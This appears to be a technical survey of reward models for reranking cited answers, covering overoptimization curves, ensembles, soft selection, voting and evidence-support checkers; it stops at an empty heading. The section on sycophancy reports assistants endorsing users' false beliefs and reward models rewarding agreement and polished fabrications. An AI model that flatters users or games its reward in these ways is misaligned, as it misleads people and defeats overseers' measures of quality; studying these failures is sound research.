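If a reward model has learned the wrong pattern from human votes, one remedy is to add training pairs constructed so that the better answer is already known, such as GopherCite's pairs of genuine and random quotations.

*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) trains a small scorer mainly on pairs of answers constructed from principles about what makes a long answer good, including that it should rest on relevant evidence. In each pair, one answer follows a principle and the other breaks it, so the label also shows which principle decided the preference, unlike an ordinary vote.

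Agreement with human preferences is an awkward way to judge the result. The paper's criteria for comparing two answers include truthfulness, which covers verifiable claims and open correction of any false premise in the question. But they also include usefulness, relevance and thoroughness, with thoroughness defined as covering the full scope of a question without omitting anything important. A judge who followed these criteria could reasonably prefer the fuller Marrow Bay answer if the remark about buses seemed credible. A scorer that matched such judgments could therefore predict preferences well and still miss unsupported details.

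Franzone and colleagues tested a similar repair using labels for whether answers were supported. They used DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs so that its probabilities can serve as scores. Training on ContextualJudgeBench's general pairs improved results on the legal test, though none of the pairs concerned law. The best mixture of legal and general pairs improved accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. A model trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also gained 16.2 points on questions about American housing law, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the law it was trained on.

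The gains depended heavily on how the pairs were constructed. If the preferred answers are mostly short refusals, a scorer can do well by learning to prefer short answers. Franzone and colleagues identify such differences in length as a key problem, and adding pairs with balanced lengths helped substantially. Constructed pairs can teach a scorer to recognize supported answers, but they can also replace one shortcut with another.

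### Why pair accuracy may not predict the chosen answer

A pair test weights all wrong answers equally, while reranking depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring answers, which may be a tiny and unusual group. The earlier reward model's only fault was ranking polished fabrications, 1 answer in 100, above everything else. It would score higher than any result described above, choosing correctly in 98.6% of random pairs of a supported and an unsupported answer, and 95.8% of the time when one supported answer is compared with three unsupported ones.

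A much worse reward model might score one in ten supported answers above everything else and score all other answers at random. Its pair accuracy would be 55%. The table again assumes that about 30% of samples are supported.

| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Winner supported, n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, but fooled by rare fabrications | 98.6% | 73% | 53% |
| Poor, but never wrong at the top | 55% | 36% | 90% |

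The first model is far better than the second with four candidates but far worse with 64. Both models are extreme cases, and real reward models may not behave like this.

The best evidence that scores on these tests usually predict how well a reward model reranks answers comes from Malik and colleagues. They drew 16 answers to each question in seven standard test sets from an 8-billion-parameter model and had 113 reward models each pick the best one. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it chose, and factuality was the best predictor of the test's six areas. RewardBench 2 mixes answers from different models, whereas reranking compares answers from one, so they also tried taking all four answers in each item from the same model. This made the factuality items neither clearly harder nor clearly easier.

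Some of that correlation comes from including very bad reward models that are easy to rule out. Malik and colleagues give individual results for 17 reward models, including three weak ones from a control group with deliberately reversed training labels. The correlation between benchmark score and selection result works out at 0.92 across all 17, but 0.66 without those three. One reward model scored 66.7% on the benchmark and another 60.0%, but the first selected worse answers, averaging 50.0 against 53.6. The first was trained only on the Skywork collection, so a low factuality score despite a good average may well explain this reversal.

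The result also depends on which model writes the answers. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models but dropped them for this experiment because too many of the 16 answers were right, which left the reward models little to distinguish. Most systems in use today are stronger still. For them, the cases that matter are difficult questions on which only a few samples are wrong or only a few are right, and the 0.87 correlation doesn't cover those. The correlation was also lower for PopQA, a test set of short factual questions, although PopQA results also tracked results on the other test sets less closely.

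Jin and colleagues ran a similar check with documents, in which seven reward models each picked the best of 32 answers to questions that require combining several sources. The gain in accuracy had an average correlation of 0.80 with the models' scores on the matching part of RAG-RewardBench. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it contained the expected words, so the check measures correctness, and an answer with a useless citation could still pass.

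Benchmarks from 2026 give mixed results, mostly on tasks other than factual questions. In *PRMB* (2026), which concerns counselling conversations, reward models' rankings on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.63 with their rankings by best-of-n results, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. *PRMB* measured quality by similarity to a reference counsellor's wording. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) asked judges to rank several answers by how well they followed instructions. The Skywork model that tops the RewardBench 2 table had an average rank correlation of 0.133, which corresponds to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. A high score on RewardBench 2 evidently doesn't guarantee good performance on other kinds of ranking.

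*RMGAP* (2026) reports a reward model's accuracy on pairs and how often the model ranks the right answer above all the alternatives. On the second measure, a single alternative ranked above the right answer counts as a failure, as it would in reranking. The paper also checks whether rankings stay the same after a paraphrase, since a reward model can identify the best answer and still order the same answers differently when the wording changes.

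Pair accuracy is a poorer guide to the results of reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model could be excellent at choosing among 16 answers but poor at training a language model when the two models came from separate fine-tunings of the same Llama base model. Poor results from training with a reward model are therefore weak evidence that it would fail at reranking.

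A test is closer to reranking when it uses many labeled answers to each question and checks the one with the highest score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, PPE Correctness, with 2,555 prompts and 32 answers to each. Its questions come from exams, mathematics, coding and instruction following, where software can check the result. The labels can show whether the top-scoring answer is correct, but the answers quote no evidence, so the benchmark can't measure how well evidence supports them.

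## Experiments that vary the number of samples and the selection rule

An experimenter can isolate the effect of selection by drawing a large pool of candidate answers for each question, keeping the pool fixed, and using the reward model to pick the best of n candidates for n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. At each n, the experimenter records the selected answers' average reward score and their average quality on an independent measure, such as an answer key. The average score can only rise with n, so any overoptimization shows up in the measure of quality. The same pool can also be used to compare different selection rules.

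### One pool for every n

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues devised a way to estimate best-of-n performance from one pool of N sampled answers, which needs fewer samples than drawing new ones for each n. Gao and colleagues and later researchers adopted it. Any n answers from the pool are a valid best-of-n sample, so the method finds the answer the reward model scores highest in each possible subset of size n and averages the quality of those answers.

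Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the candidates by reward-model score, lowest first. The candidate in place i wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it, so its chance of winning is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each candidate's quality by its chance of winning, and adding up the results, gives the expected quality of best-of-n.

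From lowest to highest score, the four Marrow Bay candidates are the depot fire (−0.4), the bare date (0.3), the track repairs (1.1) and the buses (1.9). With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The fire wins none, the date wins one, the repairs win two and the buses win three. The winner's average score is (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 1.9) / 6, or 1.37. Only the answer about track repairs is both supported and plausible, so 2 of the 6 winners are good.

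| n | Winner's average score | Winner supported and plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.37 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.70 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.90 | 0% |

The score keeps rising as n increases, but quality peaks at n = 2. The estimates become less reliable as n approaches N, because the same few high-scoring candidates are selected from nearly every subset. At n = N, each question contributes only one answer.

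The estimator works with any measure of quality, and the choice of measure matters more than the details of the calculation. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. It predicted human preference well up to n = 64, though they expected it to overestimate preference for much larger n. Both reward models were trained on comparisons from the same group of labelers, so the second would probably also miss unsupported details that those labelers tend to overlook.

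### A large reward model in place of people

Paying people to judge thousands of answers per question is usually too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The proxies then selected answers, and the gold model scored them.

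For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence,

gain in gold score = d(α − βd),

where α sets how steeply the gain rises at first and β how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

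Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline is slow. If the peak were at n = 64, 4 candidates would provide 70% of the maximum gain and 16 would provide 94%. A system drawing 1,000 would still keep 87%, and the gain would not vanish until n reached about 890,000. Support could fall much faster if the reward model's worst errors are among the answers it ranks highest, as in the earlier example with rare fabrications.

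Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, with α and β changing smoothly as size increased. Proxies of all sizes barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data beyond that point. Using a larger model to write the answers did not reduce overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence.

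In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how far more comparisons raise that peak. Their theory treats the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and carries no information about any others, so the most it can help to find is the best of those 2M. The highest of m normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log m), which is very slow. The divergence K imposes a similar limit, so the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

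√min(log M, K).

The experiment used chat prompts, a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each proxy was trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. A straight line in M explained only 57.1%. On the √log M curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,300.

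However, each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers also used the gold model to find the best n for each proxy, which a deployed system could not do.

Extra comparisons probably also bring diminishing returns for cited answers, but neither experiment can show that they improve support. A proxy trained on plenty of data comes to resemble whatever labelled that data. A gold reward model trained on human preferences may miss unsupported details just as the raters do, in which case the gold score could rise at every n while support falls. These experiments measure the harm caused by differences between a small reward model and a large one, but they cannot detect faults that the two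 share.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied how reward models choose between a truthful correction and a persuasive answer that agrees with a user's misconception. Sycophancy here means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a false belief.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" begins by showing that assistants readily give answers that agree with a user's mistaken view. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on questions from TruthfulQA and from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In some versions the user added a weak hint, such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". The wrong hint lowered accuracy by up to 27%, affecting Llama 2 the most and GPT-4 the least. In another test, the user responded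 to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Sampled answers to such prompts could therefore easily include both truthful answers and ones that agree with the user's mistake.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the human votes used to train reward models favor sycophantic answers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or assertive. A statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a vote. Voters also tended to prefer the more truthful answer when everything else was equal.

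No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24 points. Suppose half the candidates for a question agree with the user's misconception and get a bonus of that size, while scores are otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. A single randomly drawn answer then agrees with the misconception 50% of the time, compared with about 64% for the highest-scoring of 64 candidates. A reward of similar size for truthfulness could cancel this increase.

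For both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, Sharma and colleagues used the reward model that had helped train Claude 2. As optimization became stronger, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because agreement is only one of several features that raise the reward model's score.

They also tested a "non-sycophantic" version of the same reward model. They made it without changing the weights, by placing each answer after a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful responses. Best-of-n with this version produced more truthful answers than with the original.

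This comparison may be the study's most useful result for anyone designing a reranker. Since only the prompt changed, the original reward model must already have been able to identify some truthful answers that it did not select. At least part of the problem was therefore what it rewarded, and training it on more facts would not have fixed that part. In a further test, people and reward models chose between corrections and convincing, well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief. Both tended to prefer the corrections, but not reliably.

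None of these answers quoted evidence. Recognizing a false claim takes knowledge of the subject, whereas recognizing an unsupported one requires carefully comparing it with its quotation. A designer could easily try a similar prompt that asks for answers whose quotations establish every detail. This might work if the reward model detects the buses but gives them too little weight, but it would not help if the model never detects them.

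Correcting the selection step also avoids a risk that comes with changing the model that writes the answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) links sycophancy, or agreement with a user's false claims, to the ordinary process by which models update on information in the prompt. The researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, but they warn that such interventions may make models less responsive to context in general, including the retrieved pages that some models rely on to answer questions.

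### Curves scored against answer keys

An answer key is a better independent measure than a gold model because it does not share a reward model's bias toward certain writing styles. Yu and colleagues used answer keys to score answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They drew up to 512 answers to each question in GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks), and selected among them with a reward model trained on data from OpenAssistant, an open chat project.

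| Test set | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy fell on all three, so the rise and fall is not just an artefact of gold models. The collapse on BigBench-Hard may partly reflect formatting. Guessing would score more than 1.7% on many of its tasks, so the reward model probably favored long answers that did not end in the form the grader expected. Two newer reward models of similar size performed worse on GSM8K than this one, and they also declined.

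Results on factual questions are more encouraging, but they come from smaller pools of sampled answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) drew 16 answers to each question and compared the one their reward model scored highest with a random pick. They tested three language models with three versions of the reward model. On MedReason, a set of clinical questions with plausible wrong alternatives, reranking raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 0.1 to 5.8 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, the change ranged from −1.0 to +8.7 points. Most of these accuracies have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the smaller gains may be noise.

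Fanconi and colleagues trained their reward model on whether a sampled answer's conclusion matched an expert's, not on preferences. The gains therefore show that selection works when the score has learned to track correctness. They are weak evidence about reward models trained on preferences, and with only 16 candidates, the experiment could not show the kind of decline that Yu and colleagues saw.

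Even a perfect reward model cannot select a correct answer if the language model never generated one. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) therefore uses Pass@N, the probability that at least one of N answers is correct, as the upper limit on any reranker's accuracy. In its mathematics tests, accuracy stopped improving at small N with a strong language model but kept rising with a weaker one, because larger pools were more likely to contain a correct answer. A study of cited answers could report a similar limit by counting the questions for which at least one candidate is plausible and has a quotation that establishes it. A low limit would suggest poor search or poor writing, while accuracy far below the limit would suggest that the reward model selects poorly.

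*Majority of the Bests* (2025) examines a single mathematics question that a 3-billion-parameter model answers correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-N is correct if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. For this question, the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, and the chance of success stays below 80% even for large N, though it is still far higher than with one draw.

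If a system replies "I don't know" when no candidate scores above a threshold, drawing more candidates can also make the threshold less effective. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues that on hard prompts, where acceptable answers are rare, the chance of accepting a bad answer increases with the number of candidates. Suppose every candidate for a question is bad and each independently has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance that at least one does is 5% with one candidate, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. An engineer who increases the number of candidates should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

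### Several reward models instead of one

If two reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates may get a low score from the other. An ensemble combines the scores of several models to exploit this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores for each answer:

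- The mean rule takes the average of the five scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest of the five.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the five scores, so disagreement lowers the result.

Suppose that five reward models give the Marrow Bay answer about track repairs scores of 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. They give the answer about buses 1.9, 1.7, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.9, because only the third model penalizes the unsupported detail. The averages are 1.1 and 1.5, so the mean rule selects the bus answer. The lowest scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so the worst-case rule selects the repair answer. The variances are 0.004 and 0.428. If we subtract λ times the variance from the mean, the bus answer scores higher with λ = 0.5, by 1.29 to 1.10, but the repair answer scores higher with λ = 1, by 1.10 to 1.07.

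Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and small proxies, mainly of 44 million parameters, and chose among up to 12,500 answers to each general instruction. With clean labels, all three selection rules (mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted) improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. When they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters, the improvement reached about 75%. The mean rule showed overoptimization with these noisy labels, while the other two rules showed none in either case.

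Reversing labels at random simulates only a mild form of human error, though. Random mistakes have no consistent bias, so each reward model learns somewhat different errors from them, and an ensemble can cancel these out. The raters described earlier, however, missed far more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Five reward models trained on votes like theirs would probably all learn to favor assertiveness, and none of the three rules could then correct it.

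Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much the members of an ensemble differ. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but differed much more in which answers they picked in best-of-n. Two reward models built on different copies picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for an assistant's replies.

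Reward models built on the same pretrained copy made more similar errors. They scored each other's top-ranked answers higher than reward models built on other copies did, and this difference remained in larger models. Ensembles from different copies therefore worked better than those from a single copy, and both beat individual reward models. Coste and colleagues had used the kind that takes less computation, in which all members start from one pretrained model. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys newer designs that reduce computation further, for example by having several small scoring layers share one network. Sharing most of the network seems likely to make the errors more alike as well.

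Combining Bradley-Terry models is also difficult because their scores have no natural zero, so each member may use a different zero point. The lowest of five scores might then usually come from whichever member happens to score that question low. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this during training by penalizing pairs whose two scores did not sum to roughly zero. In their setup, taking the lowest score did worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues found it among the best rules. The right rule evidently depends on the models, so it should be tested on the task at hand.

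One of the three tasks in *Helping or Herding?* resembles judging whether a source supports an answer. A model summarized news articles, and reward models judged whether each article supported its summary. The reward models were entailment classifiers trained on labelled examples rather than preferences, and the three sizes averaged 87% to 91% accuracy on validation data. Tuning the summarizer on their scores made its summaries too short, and ensembles did not prevent this because all their members tended to favor short summaries. Short summaries, like GopherCite's answer about strawberry seeds, make few claims that could be wrong.

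Reward models tuned for summary quality had the opposite effect: they led to summaries that were too long, again despite ensembles. An ensemble can be worthwhile for cited answers if its members fail on different answers, which a tester can check with pairs like those in the previous section. If all the members score the answer about the buses higher, adding more of them will not help.

Eisenstein and colleagues graded results with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Because its errors might match those of the smaller reward models, they also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to judge which answer was better. They showed it each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position, and took the majority of repeated judgments.

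### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

A single reward model can also show signs of being unsure. Yu and colleagues assume that its scores are least reliable on answers unlike those it usually sees, and they subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity in four steps:

1. Have the language model answer many ordinary prompts. No one needs to label the answers.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on those answers.
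3. For each new candidate, measure how far the prediction is from the actual activations. A large error suggests an unfamiliar answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score, and pick the candidate with the highest result.

They trained the small network only on GSM8K questions, so the other two test sets show how well the method transfers.

| Test set (accuracy at n = 512) | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
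|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped in every case, but on the two harder sets, dropping the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked even better. This result reflects how badly the reward model failed on those sets more than the merits of combining it with the penalty. Predicting the activations of a randomly initialized network, the older form of the technique, helped much less. With a penalty weight of 0.8, it reached 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for the new version.

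In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it near the bottom. The solution also did not end with a number in the required format. For a different problem, the penalty raised a concise, correct solution in the right format from 976th place to first. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from avoiding badly formatted answers, which GopherCite's fixed format already prevents.

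The penalty seems better suited to catching strange text that a reward model scores too highly, such as a reply padded with repeated phrases, than to catching unsupported details. A cited answer can look ordinary and still go beyond its evidence. For example, a language model might typically write that passengers on a closed tram line had switched to buses, so the penalty would probably not catch this claim even if the cited source doesn't say so. The penalty could also favor a wrong answer when the true answer is surprising and the usual answer is a myth.

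### Looser selection and a tuned n

If the highest scores are unreliable, a system can rely on them less. Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

With λ = 1, the rule returns the Marrow Bay answer about buses 57% of the time, the track repairs 26%, the bare date 12% and the depot fire 6%. Ordinary best-of-4 always returns the buses, so softer selection makes the good answer, the track repairs, more likely, but only about as likely as the 25% from a random pick. Softer selection reduces the harm from a bad ranking but doesn't correct it, since no value of λ makes the track repairs more likely than the buses. It also sometimes returns answers like the fire, which the reward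 model rightly scored low.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The single setting μ controls how strongly the system selects. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and a small divergence from the original model. Converting scores to percentiles roughly achieves this even spread.

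Each method has a setting to choose, and their HedgeTune algorithm chooses it from examples with known quality. It converts the reward model's scores to percentiles, estimates the average quality at each percentile, and finds the setting at which a slight increase in selection no longer changes expected quality. For best-of-n, writing q(u) for the average quality of answers at percentile u (as a fraction), the condition is

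∫ q(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is zero at this point. A curve can have more than one such point, as in the earlier counterexample, so an engineer would do better to compute expected quality at every n with WebGPT's estimator and look at the whole curve.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality among the top-scoring answers. Even when this affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In another, they reused the answers and gold model of Coste and colleagues. Soft selection reached peak quality and stayed there as n grew, while ordinary best-of-n declined. When a reward model was wrong at every level of selection, the best setting was λ = 0, which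 ignores the reward model.

Tuning n this way for cited answers requires judgments of support that don't come from the reward model. Trained readers with access to the full pages could judge 64 candidates for each of 200 questions, or 12,800 in all. That is a lot of work, but a team has to do it only once for each combination of language model and reward model, and could use the same judgments to compare all the selection rules described here. If the readers see only the quotations, they cannot spot a misleading extract, and the team will end up choosing the n that best satisfies them despite this. The n that works best on average may also be a poor choice for some questions.

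### Voting among the candidates

Majority voting needs no reward model. The system groups candidates that give the same final answer and returns the answer from the largest group. Score-weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores within each group and returns the answer from the group with the highest total.

Fanconi and colleagues compared reranking with majority voting and score-weighted voting for pools of 2 to 16 answers. Reranking did best with few candidates, when there are too few votes for a clear majority. Majority voting improved as the pool grew, and score-weighted voting did best overall. *Majority of the Bests* also combines voting with reranking, by repeatedly resampling the pool, taking the highest-scoring answer each time and returning the answer that wins most often. If best-of-n picks the right answer in 60% of these trials, a single selection is wrong 40% of the time,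 but the most frequent winner will almost always be right.

The winner of score-weighted voting can depend on the zero point of the scores, which is again a problem for Bradley-Terry scores because their zero is arbitrary. Suppose three candidates give 1871 as the year the Carrow Point light first shone and score 0.2 each, while one gives 1817 and scores 0.9. The totals are 0.6 and 0.9, so 1817 wins. If every score were 5 points higher, the totals would be 15.6 and 5.9, and 1871 would win. Summing e^score instead avoids this, because adding a constant to every score then multiplies every total by the same factor. 1871 then wins in both cases, by about 3.7 to 2.5 with the original scores. The reward model of Fanconi and colleagues has a natural zero, where an answer is rated equally likely to be good or bad, so its totals don't have this problem.

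Voting works best on short answers, which are easy to group. Two paragraphs about a tram line may agree on the main cause but differ on five details, which makes it unclear whether to group them together. Votes can also be misleading when candidates come from shared sources. With GopherCite's eight pages and 64 candidates, an error copied across five of the pages could win 40 votes. Voting will also return a popular misconception if most samples repeat it.

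After a vote on the answer, the system must also find a candidate whose quotation establishes that answer. Ten candidates may all give the year as 1871 but quote ten different sentences, some of which mention only the height of the tower.

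## Experiments that score evidential support instead of preference

A reward model trained on preferences can overrate an unsupported answer because people liked its tone or length. Ranking candidates by how well their evidence supports them avoids this error, since the score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If the score is accurate, the chosen answers should be better supported, but they could still be worse overall because readers need more from an answer than support.

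### How a support checker works

A support checker compares an answer with its sources one claim at a time. Software splits the answer into claims, often simply its sentences, and pairs each one with the retrieved passages. An entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then estimates three probabilities for each pair: that the passage establishes the claim, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, turn these into one number per answer:

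score = average over claims of the maximum over passages of [a × P(establishes) + b × P(neither) + c × P(contradicts)],

where c is a large negative weight.

The Marrow Bay answer about the buses makes three claims. Suppose the weights are 1, −0.5 and −2, and the classifier returns these invented probabilities when it compares each claim with the sentence about 1936.

| Claim | Establishes | Neither | Contradicts | Weighted |
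|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council closed the line in 1936 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Track repairs had become too expensive | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Most passengers had already switched to buses | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.50 |

The answer averages 0.46, while the one that mentions only track repairs scores 0.91, so the checker corrects the reward model's mistake. But "The line closed in 1936" scores 0.97, so a system that ranked by support alone would return it even though it doesn't answer the question of why the line closed.

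Averaging is also more lenient than the definition of "supported" used here, which covers the whole answer. If an answer has 19 established claims and one invented one, 95% of its claims are supported. Scoring each answer by its weakest claim would match the definition better, but one classifier error could then give a good answer a low score.

Such mistakes are common. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter checker with human labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, was 0.75, where guessing would get 0.5. If it were right 75% of the time on both kinds, and 12 sentences in 100 were unsupported, it would reject 9 of those 12 along with 22 supported ones. Such an imperfect checker also limits what a system gains from drawing more samples, as the earlier calculations showed.

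Splitting an answer into claims adds noise of its own. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* examines VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims and checks each against web search results. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

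### Choosing whole answers by support

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) found it hard to rank summaries with entailment models. One likely reason, which Pham and colleagues also mention, is that these models tend to accept statements that share words with the source. A summary that gets one name wrong still shares nearly all its words with the article.

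Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested reranking on ALCE, their benchmark for answers with citations. They sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, which measures how fully the cited passages support the answer's statements. Because they selected answers by citation recall, checking whether quality improved requires an independent measure, such as whether the answers contain the facts in an answer key.

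Xu and colleagues' results depend heavily on the choice of measure. They applied their score while a 7-billion-parameter model was still writing, using a tree search that extends several partial answers, scores them and concentrates on the promising ones. Averaged over six question sets, this raised the precision of the answers' attributions from 0.52 to 0.82. The share of answers that exactly matched the key rose from 25.8% to 31.2%. The same classifier guided the search and graded the attributions, which probably inflates the gain in precision. The exact-match measure does not use the classifier, but its gain may not come from selection, because the search could also fetch more documents.

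None of these designs distinguishes choosing better evidence from choosing a different answer. An experiment can do so by keeping the answer fixed.

### Choosing only the citations

In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) scored evidential support for the citations of an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long documents. The document's sentences are numbered, and after each statement the model lists the numbers of the sentences it cites. The researchers had the model write ten lists for each statement and kept the one with the highest score. Many lists were duplicates, so they chose from an average of 4.8 different lists.

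The score needs no second model and no human labels. Let C be the whole document and E the cited sentences. Then

score = log P(statement | E alone) − log P(statement | C without E).

The first term is high if the cited sentences are enough for the model to make the statement, and the second is low if the model would be unlikely to make it without them. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.20 given only the cited sentences and 0.02 given only the rest of the document. The score is log 10, or 2.3. For an irrelevant citation, the two probabilities might be 0.03 and 0.19, which gives −1.8. Citing most of the document would also score well, so Chuang and colleagues discarded citation lists longer than 384 tokens, unless they consisted of a single sentence.

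GPT-4o graded the results for citation recall and for precision, meaning whether each cited passage supports its statement. Selection alone raised both on all five datasets, and the average F1 score, which combines the two, rose 3.7 points, from 73.8 to 77.5. The gain of "up to 5.3 points" that Chuang and colleagues report also includes training the model on its own selected citations before selecting again.

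They also compared ways of choosing from the same candidates on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several documents. The last column covers all five datasets.

| Rule for choosing the list | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| List the model finds most probable | 62.7 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Longest list | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
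| SelfCite score | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |

Picking the longest list captured nearly all the gain in recall, so reporting only recall would have made this crude rule look almost as good as the SelfCite score, though the two differ in precision. The SelfCite lists are slightly longer than unselected ones, but F1 was still 66.4 with a stricter cap that kept them at about the original length.

The gain from reranking depends on the candidate answers. When Chuang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had learned how to cite sources from automatically generated examples, F1 rose by only 1.6 points and precision did not improve on any dataset.

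This kind of selection never changes the statements, so the answers remain just as useful to readers, but it also cannot remove an unsupported claim. It would keep the remark about the buses and attach the best citation available. The score also measures what the model relies on rather than what the evidence establishes. If the model has already learned that the Carrow Point light first shone in 1871, it will assign the statement a high probability with or without the page, and every list of citations will score close to zero.

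### Combining support with preference

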